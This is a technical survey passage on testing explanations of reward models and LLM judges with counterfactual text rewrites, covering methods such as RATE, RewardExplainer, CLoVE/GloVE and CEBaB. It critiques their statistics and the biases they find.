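Reber and colleagues also applied the naive estimator and RATE to several reward models that ranked highly on RewardBench. The naive estimates were much larger than RATE's for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller for sentiment. The company NCSOFT had trained one of the models to avoid several suspected biases of FsfairX, including a bias towards length. By RATE's estimates, the improvement on length was smaller than it had seemed, and NCSOFT's model may have started to penalise complexity. The researchers suggest that much of the reported "length bias" of reward models may be an artefact of naive comparisons.

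The paper shows eight randomly sampled answers from a dataset of Reddit explanations, with ArmoRM's rewards for the original, the first rewrite and the second rewrite. Across these eight, the single-rewrite estimate of the effect of length averages about 0.019, and RATE's averages about 0.002. Eight answers are far too few to establish the effect, but they illustrate how much the estimate depends on which versions a tester compares.

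In one of the eight, a short list of the advantages of solid-state drives has a reward of 0.134. The longer rewrite gets 0.174, and the version that GPT-4o shortened again gets 0.163. About three-quarters of the gain remains, which RATE would attribute to tidier writing. But the shortened version still explains points that the original only listed, so it may not be short. If the second rewrite reverses only part of the change in length, RATE compares two fairly long answers and underestimates the effect of length. Word counts for both versions would show whether this happened.

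Some concepts don't suit rewriting. When Reber and colleagues changed the sentiment of a neutral question about folding clothes and then changed it back, the final version was about clothes being "annoyingly the same size". GPT-4o also sometimes answered questions instead of rewriting them, until the prompt included an instruction not to. The researchers read samples to check that the intended concept had changed, and they acknowledge that this judgement is subjective. Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost only about $60.

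### Edits that flip a preference

RATE gives an average change in reward. Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, instead look for edits that reverse a particular choice. They start with two responses to a prompt, y₊, which the reward model prefers, and y₋. GPT-4o makes y₊ worse or y₋ better along one attribute, and the reward model compares the edited response with the other original. If

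r(x, y₊′) < r(x, y₋) or r(x, y₋′) > r(x, y₊),

the preference has flipped and the edit is a counterfactual. If not, it is a semifactual, a change that leaves the preference as it was.

The researchers used 15 attributes, including clarity, correctness, harmlessness, informativeness and verbosity. They compiled the list by prompting GPT-4o for attributes that might explain the preferences in their test sets, then merging its output with attributes from earlier work. For each attribute, GPT-4o first picked out the relevant words in a response and then edited the response around those words. Without the instruction to stay near those words, GPT-4o made larger edits. On one dataset, these edits were so disruptive that only 13% of comparisons had a semifactual for both responses, compared with 74% with the instruction.

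The next table gives the percentage of comparisons in which at least one of 15 edits flipped the preference. For the "random" edits, GPT-4o was asked to perturb the text randomly, with no attribute specified.

| Dataset | Preferred response, random | Preferred response, by attribute | Rejected response, random | Rejected response, by attribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF harmless | 64 | 76 | 38 | 85 |
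| HH-RLHF helpful | 84 | 81 | 23 | 98 |
| HelpSteer2 | 86 | 83 | 5 | 39 |

Jiang and colleagues present the figures for rejected responses as an advantage of their method, since random edits rarely improve a text enough to make it win. The figures for preferred responses matter more for testing explanations. Random edits to those responses produced a flip about as often as edits aimed at named attributes did. The random edits changed the meaning more, and one success in 15 is a low bar, but a flip after an edit for clarity is still weak evidence that clarity was responsible.

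Jiang and colleagues' prompt tells GPT-4o to make the response better or worse in the given attribute and also better or worse overall than its competitor. An edit labelled "clarity" may therefore include other improvements. They rewrite the response only once, so no second rewrite cancels these changes.

### From flips to global sensitivities

Jiang and colleagues described each reward model's general behavior by calculating a preference flip rate for each attribute. This is the share of comparisons in which the edit for that attribute reversed the model's choice. They sampled 500 comparisons from each dataset and kept those on which three small reward models agreed. Two of these models, v1 and v2, have the same architecture but different training data. The third, pythia, is larger.

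All three models scored the same edited texts, which makes comparisons between them more reliable than the flip rates themselves. The researchers ranked the attributes by flip rate for each model and compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which runs from −1 to 1. For edits to the preferred responses in the harmlessness data, τ was 0.68 between v1 and pythia, but only 0.16 between v1 and v2 and 0.10 between v2 and pythia. v2 was most sensitive to harmlessness, answer avoidance, sensitive information and neutrality. It was also the only one of the three whose training included this dataset, so the flip rates reflected a difference one would expect.

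A flip rate also depends on how close the original comparisons were. An edit that lowers the preferred response's reward by one point flips a pair whose rewards differ by 0.5 but not one whose rewards differ by 3. The same attribute with the same effect on the reward will therefore look more important in a dataset of close comparisons. The average change in reward avoids this problem but does not show whether the change affects actual choices.

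A model's sensitivity to an attribute also depends on whether the rewrite makes a preferred response worse or a rejected response better. The attribute rankings from these two kinds of rewrite had little in common, with Kendall's τ between 0.03 and 0.49 across the three models and three datasets. This resembles the difference between the average treatment effect on the treated (ATT) and on the untreated (ATU). An explanation that gives each concept one weight cannot represent this difference.

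Individual edits can reveal preferences that don't appear in the summary. In one comparison about betting on dog fights, v2 correctly preferred the response that avoided the question, but it gave that response a higher reward after GPT-4o made it disrespectful to the user. GPT-4o often made responses disrespectful by inserting "the hell" into a question such as "What do you mean?", so the researchers collected 110 such pairs and tested five reward models on them. Pythia preferred the rude version in 75% of pairs, v2 in 56% and v1 in 51%. Two better models with 8 billion parameters did so in 30% and 15%. Inserting a phrase is less likely to change other concepts by accident than editing the whole response, so this is probably the paper's most direct evidence about a single concept.

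### Comparing the effect with what people prefer

An intervention can show that a judge rewards lists, but not whether that is a fault. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) adds human preferences to the test. It studies five features that LLM-written text often has too much of: length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness. For each feature, GPT-4o answered 100 questions. As in RATE, a model rewrote each answer to increase the feature, then rewrote the result to produce a new base response. The judges compared the two rewrites.

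If Δsᵢ is the reward of the version with more of the feature minus the reward of the new base response, the skew is the share of pairs in which the judge prefers more of the feature:

Skew = (1/N) Σᵢ 1(Δsᵢ > 0).

Three people also judged each pair, and their majority choice counted as the human preference. The miscalibration rate is the share of pairs on which the judge and the human majority disagree.

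The judges were four reward models trained on the same preference data and three LLM judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The skew was 89.5% for structure (the use of lists) and 60.1% for length. With 100 questions, the standard error of a 60% rate for one judge is about 5 points, so the preference for length is far less certain than the one for lists. Miscalibration averaged 39.4% and exceeded 50% for vagueness and jargon among the reward models.

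Skew and miscalibration can differ widely. For structure, the reward models' skew was very high, but their miscalibration was only about 15% because people liked the lists too. "This reward model prefers lists" would be a faithful explanation of a preference that most readers share. For sycophancy, the reward models and people each chose the flattering version about half the time, yet they disagreed on 40.6% of pairs, only somewhat less than the 50% expected by chance. The LLM judges had a clearer fault, preferring the sycophantic version in about 75 to 85% of pairs.

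The paper's sample texts show how hard it is to change one feature alone. In the sample for jargon, the sentence grows from 9 words to 15. The sample for length also adds technical terms and a recommendation to exercise for at least 30 minutes a day. Rewriting twice doesn't remove these side effects if they appear when the feature is added and disappear when it is removed. Some of the measured preference for jargon may therefore be a preference for length, and vice versa.

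Bharadwaj and colleagues then looked for the source of these preferences in 2,500 examples of the reward models' training data. When only one of two responses had a list, people had chosen it 65.5% of the time, compared with 54.4% for jargon. On the rewritten pairs, the presence of a feature correlated on average at +0.36 with a reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's. The researchers conclude that the models exaggerate small imbalances in their training data. That is plausible for lists, but 54.4% is so close to even that the models' strong preference for jargon probably needs further explanation.

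They also trained the reward models on new examples in which the response with the added feature always loses. Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. It dropped by 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. The reward models' original preference for structure had matched people's, so training against it made them less accurate.

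### Letting people decide what an edit changed

All of these tests depend on an LLM having changed the intended concept. In the August 2026 preprint *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues have people decide whether it changed. The concept is whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence. Some edits widen the scope of a claim, for instance by replacing "some" with "all" or extending a finding to another population. Others strengthen the claim by deleting a hedge such as "may", removing the conditions under which researchers observed an effect, or adding a word like "substantially". Control edits change only the surface, such as the word order or formatting.

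One family of models wrote the edits, a second checked them for changed facts and other side effects, and a third supplied the judges. Three annotators then read each pair of sentences without knowing which was the original and decided which, if either, claimed more than the evidence supports. Their pairwise agreement was 85.2%. A majority found that 246 of the 288 edits meant to overstate a claim had done so. The other 42, about 15%, would have diluted the measured effect if the test had relied on the LLM alone. Edits meant to turn a single observation into a general truth failed much more often, with only 26 of 45 succeeding.

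Two kinds of control edit were meant to make a sentence longer without changing its meaning, but the LLM kept adding phrases that make a claim, such as "as is well known". In a first batch of 46 edits, the annotators thought that 67.4% had changed how much the sentence asserted. Revising the prompt three times did not stop this, but an automatic filter for such phrases cut the share to 10.9%. The annotators still disagreed about whether describing something more precisely changes the claim, so the researchers excluded both kinds of edit. As a result, the final study doesn't test whether longer wording alone affects the judges.

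Using a model to decide the direction of an edit would have hidden part of the result, because the judges would have seen only edits that another model could already recognise. In an earlier version of the study, the checking model had to confirm that an edit made the claim broader. It rejected all 12 of the verified edits that made a claim stronger. Each time, its response described the change but called it unimportant.

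### Invariance and sensitivity

Chen and colleagues report two numbers for each judge J. Invariance, S, is the share of control edits that leave the verdict unchanged, and sensitivity, R, is the share of overstating edits that change it:

S = Pr[J(x) = J(Tx)] for control edits T,
R = Pr[J(x) ≠ J(Tx)] for overstating edits T.

Neither S nor R is enough alone, because a judge that always returns the same verdict has S = 1 and R = 0, while one that changes its verdict after every edit has S = 0 and R = 1. The researchers asked each judge for a grade and set their own threshold for turning grades into verdicts. A more sensitive threshold raises R and lowers S, so they compared the judges at thresholds where S was at least 0.90.

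Averaged over seven judges and four domains, which the paper does not list, S was 0.945 and R was 0.319. The judges' verdicts nearly always stayed the same when the wording changed, but they also stayed the same after about two-thirds of the edits that made a claim overreach. The table gives the percentage of edits of each kind that changed the verdict.

| Judge | Control edits | Wider scope | Stronger claim |
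|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.3 | 62.9 | 50.0 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 9.4 | 47.4 | 42.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 3.2 | 47.4 | 34.9 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 4.2 | 40.5 | 22.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 9.4 | 36.2 | 14.0 |
| GLM-4.7 Flash | 2.1 | 23.9 | 10.7 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 2.1 | 9.5 | 9.2 |
| Average | 5.5 | 38.3 | 26.2 |

All seven judges noticed wider scope more often than stronger claims, though for Llama 4 Scout the difference was only 0.3 points. The average gap was 12.1 points, with an interval from 5.2 to 18.9. The researchers had decided in advance to reject their hypothesis if the gap was below 10, so the hypothesis passed narrowly. But judges noticed the removal of conditions, which counts as a stronger claim, more often than two of the four kinds of wider scope. The evidence that judges miss many overstatements is stronger than the evidence that they notice one kind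 more often than the other. The abstract also describes how pressure for accuracy affects the two kinds of overstatement, but the paper's text marks that experiment as not yet measured.

The control edits partly serve the purpose of RATE's second rewrite by estimating how often rewording alone changes a judge's verdict. This provides a baseline for the other figures, which matters for Claude Haiku 4.5 because it gave the same grade to the same item only 41% of the time when asked twice. At the chosen threshold, control edits changed only 8.3% of its verdicts, so that instability could not have caused most of its verdict changes.

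These figures also help assess explanations of the judges. For example, an explanation that ranked "avoids overstatement" among the top concepts for Llama 4 Scout would be doubtful. Even when the prompt asked this judge to grade overstatement, overstating a claim changed its verdict in only 9.3% of cases, compared with 2.1% for control edits. The concept is therefore unlikely to drive the judge's decisions when the prompt asks only for the better response. The same explanation would be believable for Claude Haiku 4.5, where the figures are 56.1% and 8.3%, but it would still need a test with the prompt that the judge normally uses.

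## Adding and removing each proposed reason

In the tests above, researchers chose the concepts before making any edits, as Jiang and colleagues did with their 15 attributes, so they could miss preferences they had not thought of. Other methods have a language model read the responses and propose reasons for the judge's decisions. LLMs can propose an almost unlimited number of plausible reasons, so the quality of these methods depends on how well they reject the wrong ones.

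### How RewardExplainer tests a reason

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, train a small language model, the explainer, to propose reasons for a particular reward model's scores. Each reason describes one behaviour that a small edit could add or remove, such as restating an equation before solving it. The test has five steps:

1. The explainer reads a prompt and two responses, and proposes a behaviour that is more evident in the higher-scoring response.
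2. An LLM marks the behaviour as present, absent or unclear in each response and copies out up to five short phrases as evidence. The reason survives only if the behaviour is clearly present in the higher scorer and absent or much weaker in the lower one.
3. A rewriting model adds the behaviour to the lower-scoring response, working around the evidence phrases.
4. The rewriting model removes the behaviour from the higher-scoring response in the same way.
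5. The reward model scores both edited responses.

If y_L and y_H are the lower- and higher-scoring responses and the superscripts mark the edits, a reason passes in both directions when

r(x, y_L⁺) − r(x, y_L) > 0 and r(x, y_H⁻) − r(x, y_H) < 0.

One prompt asks why cattle can fly. The proposed reason is that the better response answers the question directly before giving context. Putting "No—cattle cannot fly" at the start of the worse response raises its score from 0.297 to 3.031. Moving the answer to the end of the better response lowers its score from 7.062 to 5.750, so the reason passes.

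Testing both addition and removal guards against edits that always push the score the same way. For example, if any rewriting by an LLM raised the score, removing the reason would raise it instead of lowering it, and the removal test would fail. Testing both directions doesn't help when rewriting tends to improve weak responses and damage strong ones.

He and colleagues also use the test to train the explainer. The explainer first learns to imitate reasons that GPT-4o wrote for 4,825 pairs of responses. It then proposes several sets of reasons for each of 4,000 pairs, and the researchers test them all. For each pair, the reasons that pass in both directions form a preferred set, M⁺, and an equal number of those that don't form a rejected set, M⁻. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) then adjusts the explainer π to minimise

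−log σ(β[log(π(M⁺)/π₀(M⁺)) − log(π(M⁻)/π₀(M⁻))]),

where π₀ is the explainer before this stage and β controls how far π may move from it. The loss falls as the explainer becomes more likely to write the reasons that passed and less likely to write the others.

The evaluation used 300 new pairs with three reasons each. The table gives the percentage of reasons that passed for FsfairX, the reward model from RATE's typo experiment. The explainer here is Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model. For the last row, GPT-4o chose three attributes per pair from Jiang and colleagues' list.

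| Source of the reasons | Adding raises the score | Removing lowers it | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explainer after preference training | 65.33 | 58.55 | 48.44 |
| Explainer before preference training | 45.00 | 42.46 | 32.33 |
| GPT-4o | 45.64 | 43.51 | 35.57 |
| Predefined attributes | 27.44 | 28.33 | 21.05 |

Preference training raised the rate for both directions by 4.9 to 16.1 percentage points with all three explainers and all three reward models that He and colleagues tried. But the highest rate in any combination is the 48.44% in the table, so more than half of the best explainer's reasons fail.

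### What a 48% pass rate means

The appendix that defines the success criterion sets no minimum size for a score change, so even a change of 0.01 would count as a full success. In another example pair, which answers the question "Why are waves always on land?", the proposed reason is that the better response invites the user to specify a type of wave. Adding the invitation raises the score by 2.47 points, while removing it lowers the score by only 0.31, but both count as full successes. Since a reward model's scores are finely graded, almost any edit will move them slightly up or down.

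A behaviour with no influence on the score could pass by luck. If each edit were equally likely to raise or lower the score, and the two edits were independent, an irrelevant behaviour would pass in both directions 25% of the time. The reported 48.44% is well above that, but 25% may be too low a baseline because each pair consists of one response that scored well and one that scored worse. Additions are made to the lower-scoring response, whose score has more room to rise, and removals are made from the higher-scoring one, whose score has more room to fall. If arbitrary edits went the expected way 70% of the time in each direction, still independently, 49% of irrelevant behaviours would pass.

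The edits in the published examples had side effects that could produce such a bias. In the worse response about cattle, the edit gave a clear, correct answer where the original was muddled about whether cattle have wings. In the response about waves, the invitation replaced an irrelevant question about the moon. A third edit, meant to add the source of some information, changed "FM system" to "According to the statement, FM systems", which also made the noun plural, as it was in the better response. Any of these side effects might have raised the score without the named behaviour.

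Other examples are more convincing. In one, two responses try to solve 2v − 24 + 26 = 0. The first works through the steps and arrives at 24, and the second only states that v is 4. Both are wrong, since v is −1, so correctness cannot explain why the first scored 2.4 points higher. Adding a step-by-step explanation to the second raised its score by 1.3 points, and removing the explanation from the first lowered its score by 3.6.

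He and colleagues do not measure how often an irrelevant behaviour passes. They made random edits to 50 pairs, but only to compare the quality of the rewriting. Two LLMs rated each edit from 1 to 10 on whether it made the intended change and changed nothing else. Average ratings were between 9.2 and 9.6 for the method's own edits and between 1.8 and 4.2 for the random ones. Scoring the random edits with the reward model would have given a first estimate of how often irrelevant behaviours pass. A behaviour taken from another pair's explanation would be a closer comparison, provided that it passes the same evidence check, and would serve the same purpose as Judge Hack's random concepts. The paper's significance tests compare the explainer with GPT-4o and with the predefined attributes, not with chance.

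The pass rates probably also count as failures the reasons that failed the evidence check and so never reached the rewriting stage. Nearly all the FsfairX rates correspond to a whole number of reasons out of the full 900 (48.44% is 436 of 900). Including these failures would explain why adding a predefined attribute succeeded only 27% of the time, when chance would give 50%.

A rough calculation can separate the two. Suppose a share v of the reasons reach the rewriting stage, where adding succeeds with probability a and removing succeeds independently with probability b. The published rates for adding, removing and both are then va, vb and vab, so multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives v.

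| Source of the reasons | Implied share reaching the edits | Implied share of those passing both |
|---|---|---|
| Explainer after preference training | 79% | 61% |
| Explainer before preference training | 59% | 55% |
| GPT-4o | 56% | 64% |
| Predefined attributes | 37% | 57% |

Under these assumptions, the methods differ mainly in how often their reasons describe a real difference between the two responses. Among the reasons that do, the reward model reacts as predicted about equally often for every method, though slightly more often for GPT-4o's reasons than for the trained explainer's. Independence is unlikely to hold exactly, so these figures are rough. The number of reasons rejected at each step would show whether this conclusion is correct.

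Checking every edited text before scoring it would remove some of the side effects. Nussbaum-Hoffer, Calderon and colleagues (2026) do this in *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs*, where they rewrite texts to study how LLMs classify them, including how LLMs choose between two answers to a Reddit question. After each rewrite, the LLM marks all the listed concepts again. The researchers keep the text only if the target concept changed as intended and at most one or two others did. Otherwise, the LLM gets feedback and tries again, up to five times. But the same LLM makes and checks the edits, and the check would miss a change in a property that is not on the list, such as length. He and colleagues tell their rewriting model to confirm that it has removed the behaviour, but describe no separate check on each edit.

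### Grading an explainer by its own training signal

RewardExplainer's preference training favours reasons that pass the add-and-remove test, and the evaluation counts how many reasons pass that same test. The results should therefore improve somewhat even if the explanations do not become more faithful.

He and colleagues kept the 300 evaluation pairs out of the training data, so the explainer could not have memorised which reasons work for them. They also used GPT-5.4-mini to make the rewrites during training and GPT-5-mini during evaluation. An explainer that had only learned the quirks of one rewriting model should lose some of its advantage with another. But both models come from OpenAI and may share quirks. Training and evaluation also used the same evidence check, success criterion and reward model, so a weakness in any of these would affect both.

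Suppose that 40% of an explainer's reasons are true and pass 70% of the time, while the false ones pass 30% of the time because of the edits' side effects. The overall pass rate is 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.3, or 46%. Training could raise this rate by making more of the reasons true, or by teaching the explainer to propose false reasons whose edits happen to improve the text. If false reasons then passed 50% of the time, the overall rate would rise to 58% even though no more of the reasons were true.

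The edit instructions make this a practical concern because they forbid the rewriting model from fixing mistakes or adding new facts when it adds a behaviour. A reason such as "gives the correct answer" can therefore almost never pass, even when the reward model rewarded correctness, and training will steer the explainer away from it. With a vaguer reason, the rewriting model may correct the mistake while adding the behaviour. In one of the paper's examples, the worse response claims that a MacBook has four legs. Adding a description of the object's physical structure raises its score by 5.7 points, but removing the description from the better response lowers that response's score by only 0.7. Describing a flat base and a hinged screen may have contradicted the claim about legs, in which case the score rose because an error disappeared.

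The explainer gave two other reasons for that pair. Adding the three behaviours one at a time raised the score by a total of 12.8 points, but the original gap between the responses was 6.7 points. The reasons must overlap or bring in some of the same side effects, so they can't be separate contributions to the gap.

In the paper's second measure, which involves no editing, an LLM reads a reason and picks the response that fits it better. The reason counts as correct if the reward model preferred the same response. For FsfairX and Qwen3-4B, preference training raised the share of correct reasons from 73.56% to 91.56%. This measure isn't independent of the training either, because a reason could only join the preferred set if an LLM had found the behaviour in the higher-scoring response and not in the other. The increase fits the rough calculation above, in which training mainly raised the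 share of reasons that describe a real difference.

A test that the explainer had not trained on would give stronger evidence. People could write the edits, or the tester could rewrite each response twice, as in RATE. Since He and colleagues trained explainers for three reward models, they could also test each explainer's reasons on the other reward models, as in the cross-judge comparison for Judge Hack. If the reasons from the FsfairX and Skywork explainers passed equally often with both reward models, the explainers would have learned what passes the test in general and nothing specific to either model.

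### Tying concepts to words with CLoVE

Reasons for single decisions still have to be combined into a description of the judge's overall behavior. For the reward model RM-Mistral, He and colleagues clustered the reasons from 100 pairs and had LLMs condense them into 15 general preferences. One is for plain answers with few digressions, and another is for answers that go beyond the question to give background and broader implications. Each may hold for different prompts, but the list includes neither conditions nor weights, so it can't be used to predict which preference will decide a given comparison.

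Gajcin and colleagues study judges that label prompts as harmful or harmless, and build rules that include the considerations on each side. Their local method, CLoVE, uses a separate LLM to write an argument for each possible label and extract the argument's main points as concepts. The LLM is separate because judges of this kind often output only a label.

CLoVE then uses LIME, a standard method that removes words from a text, records how the classifier's output changes and fits a simple model to find the words that affect the output most. CLoVE uses another prompt to have an LLM check whether these words support each concept, and drops the concepts they don't support. For the question about cutting the heads off fish, the important words are "cut off" for the harmful label, and "fish" and "cooking" for the harmless one.

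Gajcin and colleagues describe the surviving concepts as "causally sufficient to flip the outcome", but the procedure doesn't test this. LIME intervenes on words, and an LLM then decides which concepts those words support. The words "cut off" could support cutting off heads, distressing imagery or violence in general. To test whether distressing imagery matters, a tester could ask how to prepare whole fish for a recipe that uses only the fillets, which is much the same task without the gruesome detail. If the judge still called the question harmful, the imagery would not have been necessary for that verdict.

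### Merging local rules with GloVE

The global method, GloVE, starts with a graph in which each concept is a node. Arrows connect the concepts that supported a decision to those that counted against it. GloVE repeatedly selects a cluster of similar concepts for the same label, such as stabbing and shooting, and prompts an LLM for a name that covers them, such as physical violence. A separate tool, FactReasoner, estimates the probability that each original concept implies the new name. Only concepts whose probability is above a threshold t merge, and their arrows move to the new node. For one of the two judges on the AgentHarm dataset, leaving out this check cut the rules' agreement with the judge from 88% to 5%.

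The check becomes weaker with each round. Gajcin and colleagues prove a lower bound on how well the original concepts support a merged one, but after N rounds the bound contains the factor tᴺ, which is about 0.59 when t = 0.9 and N = 5. The bound also concerns only the relation between concepts, so it doesn't establish that the judge uses any of them.

The finished rules have the form "harmful if u, despite v₁, v₂, …". A rule applies to a prompt that contains u and at least one of the opposing concepts. This is slightly odd, because a prompt that contains u but none of the opposing concepts does not match the rule and has to match another one.

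The next table shows how often the rules agreed with the two judges, Granite Guardian and Llama Guard. GELPE is an earlier method that builds its rules from individual words.

| Dataset | Granite Guardian, GloVE | Granite Guardian, GELPE | Llama Guard, GloVE | Llama Guard, GELPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm | 88% | 61% | 93% | 97% |
| BeaverTails | 71% | 71% | 73% | 73% |
| HarmBench | 98% | 34% | 97% | 99% |
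| OpenAIMod | 83% | 71% | 57% | 68% |
| SafeRLHF | 84% | 56% | 70% | 61% |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 95% | 22% | 97% | 99% |
| XSTest | 74% | 52% | 60% | 63% |

For Granite Guardian, GloVE does at least as well as GELPE on every dataset, but for Llama Guard it does better on only one. Agreement alone can be misleading, because a rule can score highly by always giving the more common label. Gajcin and colleagues therefore also report F1, which ignores cases where the judge and the rules agree that a prompt is harmless. On XSTest, GELPE's agreement with Llama Guard is 63% but its F1 is only 0.08, so its rules missed nearly all the prompts that Llama Guard flagged. GloVE's F1 on the same dataset is 0.66.

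The highest figures for Llama Guard are the least informative. If the judge and the rules never agree that a prompt is harmless, an agreement of A implies

F1 = 2A/(1 + A).

For AgentHarm, HarmBench and SimpleSafetyTests, this gives 0.96, 0.98 and 0.98, close to the reported 0.96, 0.98 and 0.99. Llama Guard must therefore have flagged nearly everything in these datasets, and a rule that called every prompt harmful would have matched it about as well as GloVE did. The other four datasets are a better test, and agreement on them is between 57% and 73%.

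In another experiment, which comes closer to an intervention, Gajcin and colleagues paraphrased 100 prompts from each of five datasets and measured how the accuracy of the judge and of the rules changed. On OpenAIMod, surrounding the prompts with unrelated text cut Granite Guardian's accuracy by 29 percentage points, while the accuracy of the rules rose by 4. This is a failure for an explanation of the judge, because the unrelated text changed many of the judge's decisions without a matching change in the rules' decisions. Gajcin and colleagues count it as robustness.

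The rules also did little to help people predict a judge's decisions. Of 18 participants, those who saw GloVE's rules predicted 60% of decisions correctly, and those who saw GELPE's predicted 58%. Participants rated GloVE's rules as more useful, however.

### Proposing and rejecting biases

A single pair of responses gives little protection against luck. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, test each proposal on many prompts. They studied Skywork-V2-8B, which at the time ranked first on RewardBench 2. They call a behaviour a bias if adding it raises the average reward but makes responses worse in the eyes of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which stands in for human readers. If R(A) is the average change in reward from adding behaviour A, and J(A) is the win rate that Claude gives to the responses with A, a bias has

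R(A) > 0 and J(A) < 0.5.

The researchers wrote 20 topics, such as questions about invented events, and had LLMs generate prompts for each. Six open models answered the prompts, and an LLM proposed features that separated the high-scoring answers from the low-scoring ones. To find undesirable features, the researchers reversed the scores, so when the LLM looked for faults, it was describing the highest-scoring answers.

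Each topic started with 64 candidates. In each of five rounds, a rewriting model added every candidate behaviour to a sample of responses. The researchers estimated R and J, kept the most promising candidates, and had an LLM write four variations of each for the next round. This came to about 320 candidates per topic over the five rounds, or 6,400 in total.

Variations on a proposed reason can differ greatly from the original idea, and some are features that a researcher would be unlikely to list in advance, such as triple spaces. A typo in one sampled answer prompted the proposal that the reward model gives higher scores to answers with spelling mistakes. Adding spelling mistakes lowered the average reward by 0.40. Among the variations, repeated words lowered it by 0.76, while extra spaces between words raised it by 0.91 and triple spaces raised it by 0.41.

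With thousands of candidates and only 16 or 32 prompts per estimate, some will look like biases by chance. The researchers tested the remaining candidates on new prompts, with rewriting models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. To pass, a candidate had to raise the reward and lower Claude's preference significantly after a Bonferroni correction. The researchers then removed duplicates and behaviours that people wouldn't mind, which left 17 candidates from 7 topics.

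The final test used a third set of prompts and required an effect with at least two of the three rewriting models. If the three p-values are p₁ < p₂ < p₃, the combined value is 2p₂. This value times 17, the number of candidates, had to be below .01, so p₂ had to be below about .0003. Ten of the 17 candidates met this standard for both the reward model and Claude. The other seven had already passed one round of tests on new prompts, so the count depends heavily on the threshold. Failing such a strict test does not prove that a behaviour has no effect.

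This protects against lucky results much better than RewardExplainer's criterion does, but the rewrites can still have side effects. Wang and colleagues compare each rewrite with the original response, which is the single-rewrite method that RATE corrects. Using three rewriting models helps only to the extent that their side effects differ.

Some side effects of an edit are unavoidable because they come from adding the behaviour itself. In one example, the original response to a question about sneaking into a concert is a five-word refusal. An edit meant to add common mistakes that get people caught lengthened the response to 29 words. The reward model might have preferred any relevant sentence to a bare refusal. Adding a harmless sentence of the same length to the same refusals would test this. The effect of adding triple spaces is easier to interpret because the words stay the same.

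A confirmed behaviour may also be only one example of a broader preference. For questions about invented events, the search proposed quotations attributed to a named official. Wang and colleagues suspected that the reward model favoured specific but false details about the event more generally, and wrote their own description to test this. Adding such details raised the reward by 2.52 on average, while Claude gave the altered responses a win rate of only 15.6%. Other preferences apply only to some kinds of prompt. For example, the reward model favoured lists in how-to guides, but not across a broad mixture of prompts.

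To find out what the search might miss, the researchers added artificial biases to a reward model's scores, such as a bonus for opening with "Sure" or "Certainly". The LLM often proposed the right feature even when they added a lot of random noise to the scores. It did best when a moderate share of the sampled responses had the feature, and it can't propose a feature that none of them has. The test covered only the first round of proposals, with ten runs per condition. The reward model may therefore still have biases on the 13 topics that produced no candidates, particularly biases involving features that rarely or never appeared in the six models' answers.

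## Comparing a whole explanation with measured effects

An explanation of a judge usually ranks or weights many concepts, but Judge Hack tested only the top four, and RewardExplainer checks each reason separately. An explanation can pass either test and still be wrong about most of its list. To score the whole list, a tester measures every concept's effect by intervention, then compares these effects with those the explanation predicts.

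### Order, size and sign

For each concept i, let mᵢ be the effect that the explanation predicts and eᵢ the effect that the tester measures, for example by rewriting responses and averaging the change in the judge's score. With k concepts, the tester can calculate:

- sign agreement, the share of concepts for which mᵢ and eᵢ have the same sign
- order agreement, the share of pairs i, j for which mᵢ − mⱼ and eᵢ − eⱼ have the same sign
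- size error, (1/k) Σᵢ |mᵢ − eᵢ|

Order agreement is 1 for a perfect ranking and averages 0.5 for a random one. Without ties, Kendall's τ equals 2 × (order agreement) − 1.

Suppose an explanation of a judge that scores from 1 to 10 covers four concepts.

| Concept | Measured effect | Predicted effect |
|---|---|---|
| Depth | +1.2 | +1.2 |
| Directness | +0.8 | +0.1 |
| Politeness | +0.3 | +0.3 |
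| Jargon | −0.5 | +0.6 |

The explanation is exactly right about depth, its top concept. Adding depth raises the score by 1.2 points, compared with an average of 0.45 for a concept chosen at random, so the explanation would pass a test of its top concept. But it puts only three of the six pairs of concepts in the right order, all involving depth, so order agreement is 0.5, no better than guessing. Sign agreement is 0.75 because the explanation has the wrong sign for jargon, which the judge penalises. The size error is 0.45 points and comes entirely from directness and jargon.

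Many explanations rank concepts by importance, ignoring the sign. When the sign is ignored, jargon has a measured importance of 0.5, above politeness, and order agreement rises to four pairs in six. The explanation looks better, even though following it on jargon would lower a writer's score. A tester who ranks by importance should therefore also report sign agreement.

Comparing sizes also requires a common unit. A concept weight from a logistic regression is a change in log-odds, so the tester has to convert it into a predicted change in the judge's choice probability before comparing it with a measured change. The tester can compare how the concepts rank without this conversion, as long as the concepts change by comparable amounts.

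Even a perfect explanation will not always match the measured order, because the measurements are noisy. If two true effects differ by d and the measured difference has a standard error of s, the measurement puts them in the right order with probability Φ(d/s), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is 84% when d equals s. Measuring the effects twice on separate prompts roughly shows how much agreement is possible.

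No one appears to have published this comparison for a judge's full list of concept weights. The method comes from research on other language-model tasks.

### CEBaB and its edited restaurant reviews

In *CEBaB* (2022), Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues built the first large benchmark of this kind for text. They paid people to edit 2,299 restaurant reviews, each time making one of four concepts (food, service, ambiance or noise) positive, negative or unmentioned. This produced 15,089 texts. Five other people labelled each one, and the majority label matched the goal of the edit 99% of the time.

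The reference effect for a single text is again f(x′) − f(x). Here f gives a probability for each star rating, so the effect is a list with one number per rating. Abraham and colleagues use three distances to compare this list with the one an explanation predicts. Cosine distance depends only on the directions of the two lists, the difference between their norms depends only on their magnitudes, and L2, the straight-line distance, depends on both.

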